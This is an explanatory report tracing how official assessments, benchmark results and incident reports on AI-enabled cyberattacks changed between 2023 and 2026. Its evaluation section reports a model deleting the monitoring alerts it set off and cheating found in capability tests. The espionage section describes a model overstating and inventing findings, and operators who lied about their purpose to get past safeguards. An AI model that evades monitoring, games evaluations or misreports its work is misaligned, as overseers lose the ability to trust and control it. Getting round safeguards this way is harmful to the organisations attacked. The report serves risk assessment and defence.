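# How expert opinion on AI cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk shifted from 2023 to 2025

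## The question and the official assessments of 2024 and 2025

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to break into a computer system to steal from it, spy on it or stop it working. Chatbots built on large language models (AI systems trained on vast amounts of text and computer code) reached the general public in late 2022, and governments and security researchers have argued ever since about how much such systems help attackers. For the first two years, most of them thought AI made familiar techniques cheaper and quicker but did little for the difficult parts of hacking. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, a leading AI company, was speaking of an inflection point, and its rival OpenAI was preparing for models with what it calls "High" cyber capability.

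People who disagree about this shift are often arguing about different claims. The capability claim is that AI models can do more of the work of hacking than they used to. The use claim is that real attackers are getting results from AI that they would not have got otherwise. The catastrophe claim is that AI cyberattacks could cause mass casualties or very large economic losses. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A model may break into a practice network while criminals keep sending the same phishing emails as before, and criminals may double their income with AI without anyone coming close to blacking out a city.

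### How an intrusion works

Many break-ins depend on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, explains in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) that once the vendor issues a fix, the flaw becomes "known" and attackers have to find machines that nobody has updated. Finding a zero-day usually takes original research, while exploiting a known flaw depends more on speed. AI might help with either.

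An attacker typically begins with reconnaissance, finding out who works at the target and which of its systems can be reached from the internet. The attacker then gets in by using an exploit or by tricking someone. Tricking people is called social engineering, and its most common form is phishing, which means sending a message that gets someone to give up a password or open a harmful file. The attacker now controls one machine, probably an unimportant one, and moves from there to the machines that matter (lateral movement), picking up passwords and permissions on the way. Finally, the attacker copies data out (exfiltration) or does damage, as in ransomware attacks, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

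Uplift is the extra ability an attacker gains from AI beyond what existing tools and knowledge already allowed. Autonomy is the share of an attack that an AI system carries out without a person directing each step. An attack can involve much of one and little of the other. A gang with no Portuguese speaker gets real uplift from a model that writes a fluent phishing email in Portuguese, even though the model acts with almost no autonomy. A model that runs a whole intrusion by itself is highly autonomous, but a skilled team that could have done the same job without it mainly saves time and can run more attacks.

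### What counts as a catastrophe

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy the company uses to decide what safeguards a dangerous model needs, has since April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California set a much lower threshold in SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that an AI model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars in property damage or loss. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists cyber offence among the systemic risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess, but attaches no casualty figure or sum of money to it.

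The Californian and European texts also differ over what the AI has to do. SB 53 covers a cyberattack that a model conducts with no meaningful human oversight. A billion-dollar attack by a criminal gang that used a model as an assistant would seem to fall outside that part of the definition. The European code also covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or raise the impact those actors can achieve.

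The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from an attack in 2025, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, and the NCSC said the attack contributed to UK growth being only 0.1% in the third quarter of that year. Even so, the direct costs were roughly a quarter of California's billion-dollar threshold and well under a hundredth of OpenAI's. They leave out what suppliers lost, so the true gap is smaller. The NCSC also cites government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. Ordinary cybercrime can evidently add up to a very large sum without any single incident meeting these definitions, so a forecast of more cybercrime is not a forecast of catastrophe.

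### January 2024: uneven help

On 24 January 2024 the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the following two years. Its analysts drew on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources, which gives their judgements weight but means outsiders can see very little of the evidence. Its terms for likelihood follow the numerical ranges used by British intelligence analysts: "almost certain" means 95% or more, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, a "realistic possibility" 40 to just under 50%, and "unlikely" 25 to 35%.

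The main part of the document is a table of how much uplift AI would give different attackers at each stage. On its scale, "moderate uplift" ranks below "uplift".

| Stage | Less-skilled attackers (hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists) | Organised crime, capable states and the firms that sell to them | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate | Moderate |
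| Phishing and other social engineering, passwords | Significant, from a low base | Uplift | Uplift |
| Malware and exploits | Moderate, from a low base | Minimal | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Lateral movement | None | Minimal | Minimal |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The largest gain in the table goes to the least skilled people, at the stage that needs the least technical skill. That gain is "from a low base", so a novice may improve a great deal and remain far below a professional. The row on lateral movement is probably the most important for catastrophic risk. A convincing email gets an attacker onto a laptop, but crippling a hospital group or a power company generally means getting from that laptop to the systems that keep the place running, and the NCSC expected AI to give almost nobody meaningful help at that stage.

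The analysts expected malware, exploits and lateral movement to keep depending on human experts in the near term, so any limited uplift would go to attackers who were already capable. They thought AI might generate malware that evaded security filters, but only if it was trained on good exploit data, and they saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough of it. This reasoning is sensible for purpose-built hacking models but fits less well with what followed, when general-purpose models became better at hacking along with programming, without needing a state's malware archive. The analysts did add that expertise and resources might matter less as better models spread.

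They still expected that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks", and that it would likely add to the global ransomware threat by making it easier for novices to gain access. "Little uplift" therefore describes early official opinion accurately only for advanced techniques. By the end of that year, the NCSC (2024) annual review described criminals as already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks.

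The NCSC also based its January forecast on the stated assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the two years. It defined this loosely as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and gave artificial general intelligence as an example. It warned that any such breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and zero-day exploits. The calm part of the forecast depended on this assumption, but the definition is so loose that it is hard to say exactly when the assumption would have failed.

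### May 2025: vulnerability research moves to the top

In 2024 the NCSC's analysts treated vulnerability research as one of several skilled tasks that AI might make somewhat more efficient. Sixteen months later, in the assessment of 7 May 2025, they judged it highly likely that the most significant AI development in cyber would come from using AI to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them.

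The NCSC said that attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of their disclosure, and that AI would almost certainly shorten this interval, leaving system owners less time to install fixes. It also thought it highly likely that attackers skilled enough to adapt existing models or build their own would get better at finding zero-days. If defences lagged or stayed as they were, there was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI-assisted defence by then, and expected a divide between organisations that kept pace and a large proportion that did not.

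They were more conservative about autonomy, judging fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and saying that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". On the scale they used, "unlikely" means roughly a one-in-four to one-in-three chance. Readers who found this reassuring may have missed how high that is for attacks that would change the whole subject within about two years.

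In 2025 the NCSC kept much of its earlier view. It still expected AI to improve existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors", and thought that in the near term only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations. But it replaced the assumption about transformative AI with a short warning, "Technical surprise is likely." Neither assessment gives a probability of catastrophe. The closest statement is the sentence about critical systems becoming more vulnerable, which does not address whether anyone would exploit that vulnerability or how bad the result would be.

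### The International AI Safety Report

A second official assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments set up after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and its advisory panel has members from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The interim edition of May 2024 accepted that AI could help with social engineering and raise the skills of individual attackers, but found no substantial evidence that it could automate sophisticated hacking tasks and so tip the balance towards attackers. The full edition of January 2025 reported that attackers were beginning to use AI and that AI systems could manage tasks of low and medium complexity. It described the risk as growing but still limited.

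In an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI performance in test environments "is translating into real-world impacts", both harmful and beneficial. They cited a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted across 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%. For evidence of malicious use, they relied on AI companies' own reports that state-linked and criminal groups were turning to models to analyse disclosed vulnerabilities, write code for hacking tools and develop ways to avoid detection. But they also found "significant weaknesses" in AI systems' ability to carry out full attack sequences without human guidance, and named collaboration between people and AI as the main near-term threat.

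That closely resembles the NCSC's view because Bengio and colleagues cite the NCSC's forecast to 2027 for several of their main judgements, including this one about full attack sequences, though they also cite other work. The agreement between two official bodies in 2025 should therefore count for rather less than two independent findings.

The official assessments left open the offence-defence balance, meaning whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker needs only one critical flaw, while a defender must find and patch all of them to guarantee security. But an attack usually takes several steps, and defenders can catch it at any of them. AI that finds flaws serves both sides, so much depends on who runs it first and how quickly system owners install the fixes. Given the divide the NCSC expected between organisations, the balance could favour defenders at a large bank and attackers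 at a small hospital in the same year.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated that since January 2025 "evidence of actors using AI to conduct real-world attacks has emerged". It noted that developers were increasingly reporting such use, including by attackers with links to nation-states. Anthropic had announced the best-known case, an espionage campaign, in November 2025. The report was more cautious about how much the evidence could show. Evaluations may understate a model's abilities by failing to draw them out, and outside testers had reportedly got more from some models than pre-release tests had. Evidence about attackers comes mostly from incident reports, which rarely show whether AI or something else caused a trend. In under two years, the report had gone from describing the use of AI in attacks as possible to describing it as documented, but the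 size of the effect had still not been measured.

### What the NCSC revised in 2026

In November 2026 the NCSC published its annual review and a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. Constantin reports that in the review the NCSC judged it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations. In 2025 the NCSC had called greater vulnerability of critical systems a realistic possibility, so the ransomware forecast is both firmer and more specific.

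The analysts' view of attack techniques, though, was much the same as in 2024. In the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), they judged AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still began with known flaws, stolen credentials or social engineering. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" within months, but said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (quoted in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, 2026). He blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for far too long.

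The sharper break came on 1 December 2026, in a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, got through the whole network in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. Nobody was defending the network, which was smaller than most real ones, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but considered it "possible – perhaps likely"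 that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its security standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable.

A model has carried out an attack from start to finish with no person in the loop, a year before the end of the period covered by the NCSC's forecast of "unlikely to 2027". This amounts to a revision of that forecast, at least for capability, though the test did not show whether the model could do so unnoticed against defenders who are watching. The NCSC itself now advises organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is likely out of date. Its expectation that only highly capable states would reach AI's full potential is at least as outdated. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects comparable ability to reach open models, which anyone can download and run, during 2027.

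## Controlled tests: from little measured benefit to warnings of high risk

Researchers running a controlled test can switch off a model's safeguards, set its budget and see exactly how far it got, none of which is possible for investigators reconstructing a real attack from a victim's logs. Tests are less realistic, however, and some designs are much less realistic than others.

A human uplift trial sets people similar hacking tasks with and without an AI model and compares the results. It is the only common design that measures uplift directly, but people vary so much in skill that a small trial can detect only a large effect. Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are much cheaper. The tester hides a string of text, the "flag", behind a security weakness, and a computer can check whether the model found it. But a CTF tests one skill at a time, along a path set in advance. Testers can also have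 a model look for flaws in software that people use. Any new flaw it finds is real, but finding a flaw is still some way from breaking into a system. A cyber range, a simulated network, comes closest to a whole attack, but most ranges have had nobody defending them.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats CTF scores as a stand-in for uplift, because each challenge corresponds to a skill that an attacker needs. That seems a bit generous. Solving a challenge alone shows that a model has the skill, but not that a person using the model becomes a better attacker, which few researchers have tested.

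### 2024: school-level challenges and one human trial

In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, published results for five publicly available models. It gave each model three tries at 83 cybersecurity challenges written for high-school students and 12 written for university students. The best models solved more than half of the school challenges. On the university set, they sometimes reverse engineered a file (worked out what a program does without its source code) but made no other progress. AISI also wrote ten private challenges in case the models had memorised published solutions, and the models did about as well on those.

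Two months later Meta published an uplift trial alongside its Llama 3 models. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour attacking a practice machine with only search engines for help, then an hour attacking a different machine of similar difficulty with the largest Llama 3 model as an assistant. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished an attack in either hour.

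Wan and colleagues acknowledged that their trial could detect only large effects, so it does not prove that the model gave no help. A 22% gain for novices would matter if it were real. Every volunteer did the unassisted hour first, so practice may have inflated the model's measured benefit. Some sessions also overran into people's meetings, which would have reduced it. The results suggest that any benefit in mid-2024 was too small or too inconsistent for a trial of 62 people to detect.

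The same model did worse on its own. In 85 runs of a simulated ransomware attack, it found open ports and sometimes spotted weaknesses, but every attempt to exploit one failed. Wan and colleagues had not tried more elaborate prompting or agent software, which might have helped. They noted that startups such as XBOW had announced products for autonomous hacking, but they saw no evidence that AI beat conventional methods at finding flaws in full-sized, real programs. OpenAI also rated its 2024 models low for cyber risk. These results fit the NCSC's January 2024 judgement that AI offered most attackers minimal help with exploits.

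### 2025: repeated attempts and flaws in real software

The scores rose quickly the following year. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports results on 37 of the 40 problems in Cybench, a set of CTF problems from professional-level competitions. With ten attempts at each problem, Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about seven months later, solved 76.5%. Sonnet 4.5 also solved more problems with one attempt at each than Claude Opus 4.1, released only two months before it, solved with ten.

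CyberGym tests models on real open-source projects. In its main task, the model gets a rough description of an old flaw and has to trigger it. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 28.9% of the time with a spending limit of $2 per flaw, and 66.7% of the time with thirty attempts, which cost about $45. It also found previously unreported flaws in 5% of targets with one attempt, and in over 33% of projects with thirty.

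If every project were equally hard and every attempt independent, a 5% chance per attempt would grow over thirty attempts to 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The actual figure was less than half of that, so the projects must differ a good deal in difficulty. The model succeeds on some after a few tries and fails on others in all thirty, perhaps because they contain nothing it can find. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker a lot but don't guarantee success.

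The thirty-attempt score is realistic for someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer, because they can fail 29 times without anybody noticing. On a company's live network, each failure may set off an alarm, so the single-attempt score is a better guide.

Within months of Meta's sceptical verdict, AI systems began finding flaws outside benchmarks. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for the big AI developers, describes much of this record. In autumn 2024 Google's Big Sleep system found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that existing automated tools had missed. Google announced Big Sleep's first 20 discoveries in August 2025, and its public list had passed 70 by late that year. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, finalists detected 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% a year earlier.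 (Bengio and colleagues gave 77% for what they described as a single system.) The researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a remotely exploitable zero-day in the Linux kernel, though with only about one real finding for every fifty false ones.

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones, and a raw count of discoveries doesn't measure their severity or how much human checking they required. Even so, Wan and colleagues' statement that there was no evidence of AI beating older methods on real software was out of date within a few months.

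### Two companies issue warnings

On 3 October 2025 Anthropic declared "an inflection point for AI's impact on cybersecurity". It cited its own test scores, the DARPA competition, the flaws that other laboratories' models were finding, and criminals and spies it had caught using Claude. Anthropic was somewhat vague about what would follow, saying that progress "could become quite fast or usage could grow quite quickly". The first prediction is about capability and the second is about use, and neither predicts catastrophe. Anthropic also conceded that many of Sonnet 4.5's skills did not yet match those of security professionals.

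OpenAI followed on 10 December with *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The main evidence was a rise in CTF scores from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company said it would now plan as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability, meaning the model could either write working zero-day exploits for remotely breaking into well-defended systems, or give an attacker real help with a complex, hard-to-detect intrusion into a business or industrial site, intended to cause physical or economic effects.

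OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives the 76% score as the model's success rate with twelve attempts at each challenge. Much of the rise from 27% seems to have come from the model's ability to work for longer. OpenAI had trained it to keep working after it filled its context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), and let it use up to ten windows in these tests. Irregular tested the same model without making full use of that feature and found it no better than GPT-5, perhaps slightly worse. The model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one.

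Fouad Matin of OpenAI more or less confirmed this in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, naming the ability to work for long periods as the driving force. He added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". Attackers who use the model still gain that ability, but it helps them most against systems that nobody is monitoring.

Both companies presented their own products as a remedy for the danger they described, so their warnings deserve some suspicion. Anthropic's post promoted Sonnet 4.5, quoted satisfied customers at the security firms HackerOne and CrowdStrike, and urged organisations to start using AI in their defences. OpenAI's post promoted Aardvark, its tool for finding and fixing flaws, and a forthcoming programme to give vetted defenders access to stronger capabilities. But OpenAI also published Irregular's unflattering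 results and rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below "High", partly because the model made too many mistakes when it had only one attempt at each target.

### The first "High" model and Claude Mythos Preview

On 5 February 2026, eight weeks after the warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that this was "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states more cautiously that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

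The evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 range scenarios at least once in sixteen tries, compared with 9 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In one scenario it worked out unprompted that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, reverse-engineered it and broke in. But it failed three scenarios, including one that required evading a network's detection rules and another that required forging a trusted certificate. It also solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks.

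In the detection scenario, the model at first found a key that the testers had accidentally left in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system, and deleted the alerts it had set off. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model failed. Such behavior is hard to score. The model avoided the problem it was supposed to solve, but an intruder who found the key would surely have used it too. The difficulty extends well beyond this test, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

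Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations to secure important software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported far better results than any from 2025. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

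In 2024, the NCSC expected AI to give attackers almost no help in moving through a network, which is much of what this range requires. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. The range had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alerts.

Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology (the computers that run physical machinery). Of these tests, this one is the most relevant to mass casualties. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. That weakens any argument that AI cannot attack industrial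 systems, though again nobody was defending the simulated plant.

Scores on CyScenarioBench also rose. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists a success rate of 29.2% for Mythos Preview, two months after GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the challenges. Liu and colleagues, whose tests ended in January 2026, had found that models consistently failed challenges that needed long-range planning. This was accurate for the models they tested but out of date by April.

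### Inflection or steady trend?

In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in June that none of this should have surprised anyone, because cyber capabilities had stayed on a long-standing trend. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers in early 2025 had forecast that scores on a well-known software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. He also pointed to discoveries in real software: one flaw in SQLite during DARPA's competition in 2024, 15 zero-days found by Berkeley researchers in spring 2025, and then 20 found by Big Sleep.

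His evidence is good, but the benchmark measures programming, and a handful of discoveries by different teams with different budgets is hardly enough to establish a trend. AISI has tried to measure the trend in hacking ability directly. It estimates how long each of its tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task a model completes 80% of the time under a fixed limit on computing. For Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic launched along with its claim of an inflection point, that length was 16 minutes.

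According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by almost 6. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus Research found a similar acceleration, with a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024.

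These estimates are unreliable for the most capable models. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt, so the tasks can no longer measure how good the best models are.

Epoch AI examined most carefully whether the new models continued the trend or jumped ahead of it, and it assessed writing exploits and finding flaws separately. Combining about fifteen benchmarks, it found Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of trend, mostly on writing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Epoch AI could not tell whether there had been a jump in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations in May 2026 were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to the search, and older models might have found many of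 the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned.

So Meserole is probably right about finding flaws but wrong, or at least too sweeping, about exploiting them. "Inflection point" was a fair description in October 2025 if it meant that models had become good enough to be useful in practice. A quantity that doubles at a constant rate will seem to speed up suddenly when it passes the level where people start to care about it. If the phrase meant that progress had sped up, the public evidence did not yet support it, since AISI still estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November. The later measurements suggest that Anthropic was right about the speed-up as well.

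### How quickly open models catch up

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their customers and cut off those who misuse a model, but nobody can do this with open-weight models that people run on their own machines. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on individual hacking tasks, but on The Last Ones it got only about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

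Safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking again. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. Given the thirty-attempt results, that price difference could matter nearly as much as the capability gap.

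At a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open model matching Mythos Preview would have become available to anyone between August and November 2026. AISI warned against that extrapolation because the open models had only caught up with systems from before the April jump. In a joint assessment, also in July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American closed models.

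## Reports of real attacks and the dispute over how much AI did

Most public evidence about how attackers use AI comes from the companies whose models the attackers used. An AI company can read what a hacker typed to its model but usually cannot see what happened afterwards on the victim's network. Security firms that investigate break-ins find the malware but rarely the AI conversation that produced it. Neither learns much about attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

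### The early reports: a productivity tool

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft shut down accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) says the groups had been translating technical papers, fixing errors in code, looking up public information and drafting text that was probably for phishing emails. OpenAI said this fitted its earlier tests, in which GPT-4 had offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what hackers could already do without AI. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) compared one Chinese group's questions to using a search engine. Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring.

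The two companies had started with hackers Microsoft was already tracking. That was a good way to learn the habits of established spies, but it would have missed a novice whom AI had just made dangerous.

Google came to much the same view in January 2025, after studying groups linked to more than a dozen countries. Its analysts found that its Gemini chatbot had helped with several phases of an attack but had not given the groups any new methods, according to Fortune (2025). They wrote that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be", as quoted by Computer Weekly.

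In August 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which a criminal had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic called this "vibe hacking". The model did some of the hacking itself, but the attacker got into internal networks through compromised VPNs (remote-access connections), and people were still directing the work, as Anthropic noted three months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

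### Google's "new operational phase"

On 5 November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse". It said attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains and were deploying malware that used AI in new ways. It listed five examples, three of which Google had seen in real operations.

Even three is a generous count, because one of them, FRUITSHELL, doesn't use AI at all and only carries text meant to fool AI-based security tools. Another, QUIETVAULT, steals programmers' credentials and uses AI tools already on the victim's machine to search for more. The most striking was PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian group APT28 used against Ukraine. (In 2024, Microsoft had described largely the same group asking chatbots about satellites and radar.) PROMPTSTEAL requested commands from an open-weight model to collect system information and copy documents,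 then ran whatever came back. A competent programmer could have written those commands into the malware, so the AI probably helped the attackers only a little.

A fourth program, PROMPTFLUX, was designed to use Gemini to rewrite its own code and evade antivirus software. Its author had disabled the self-rewriting function in samples that Google examined, and the program could not yet compromise a device.

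Google was right that this was new, but it had little evidence that it made attacks more damaging. Three months later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that state groups had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign on 13 November 2025. It had detected the operation in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, so most of the targets were apparently not breached.

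The hackers had built what Anthropic calls a framework, a program that ran several copies of Claude Code and connected them to ordinary open-source tools for security testing. After an operator entered a target, the framework broke the attack into small tasks, gave them to Claude and tracked the results. The operators also lied about the purpose of the work to get past Claude's safeguards.

Claude mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested exploits. It then reported to a human operator, who decided whether to go ahead. Inside a network, it gathered passwords and certificates and worked out which systems they opened. In early 2024, the NCSC had expected AI to help almost nobody with this kind of work, known as lateral movement. Operators had to approve the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and they made the final decision about what data to take.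 At one technology company, Claude searched the databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. Anthropic believes the group later passed its access to other teams.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that turned out not to work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Because people made so many of the decisions, the campaign did not contradict the NCSC's forecast that fully autonomous attacks were unlikely by 2027.

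### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently, leaving people with 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It based this on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish a calculation. It did give times for two typical tasks. The last column below compares low figures with low and high with high.

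| Task | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3–4% |
| Searching and copying a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4–5% |

Time is a poor measure of how much of the work AI did, though measured that way, people did even less than Anthropic's headline figure suggests. A conventional vulnerability scanner can run all night after someone spends a minute setting it up. It would count as more than 99% autonomous, but nobody would conclude that it had replaced a hacker.

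The figure also leaves out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). Suppose that took 80 hours (an invented number), and that each of 30 targets then took four hours of Claude's time and ten minutes of an operator's. Counting the preparation would raise people's share of the total time from 4% to 41%.

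However, attackers can reuse a framework. If the same group attacked 300 organisations, the human share would fall to about 10%, even counting preparation. Leaving out preparation therefore greatly affects estimates of how autonomous this campaign was, but matters much less for how autonomous later campaigns could be, especially if other attackers can copy or buy a working framework.

Anthropic also argued that the pace, which peaked at several operations per second, proved that the model was working autonomously. The pace does prove that nobody was typing each instruction, but not how many of the decisions came from Claude and how many from rules the hackers had written into the framework.

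### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can search for on their own systems. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that investigators usually publish these indicators, and that without them defenders could not tell whether the same campaign had hit their own systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Everyone else still has no way to check Anthropic's account. The Stack pointed out that the security firm Volexity had published indicators in a similar case a month earlier, when it reported on another group that was using language models and was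 believed to be linked to China.

Beaumont also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agreed about the tools, but argued that a campaign that needs hardly any custom malware is easier for other groups to copy. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the danger is greatest for organisations that don't use the detection methods already available.

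Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get such reliable work out of a model that so often frustrates everyone else, as did Murray. Anthropic's own account partly resolves this doubt, because the model's work was apparently unreliable. It invented findings and had a low success rate, but the attackers put up with both because trying another target took a few minutes.

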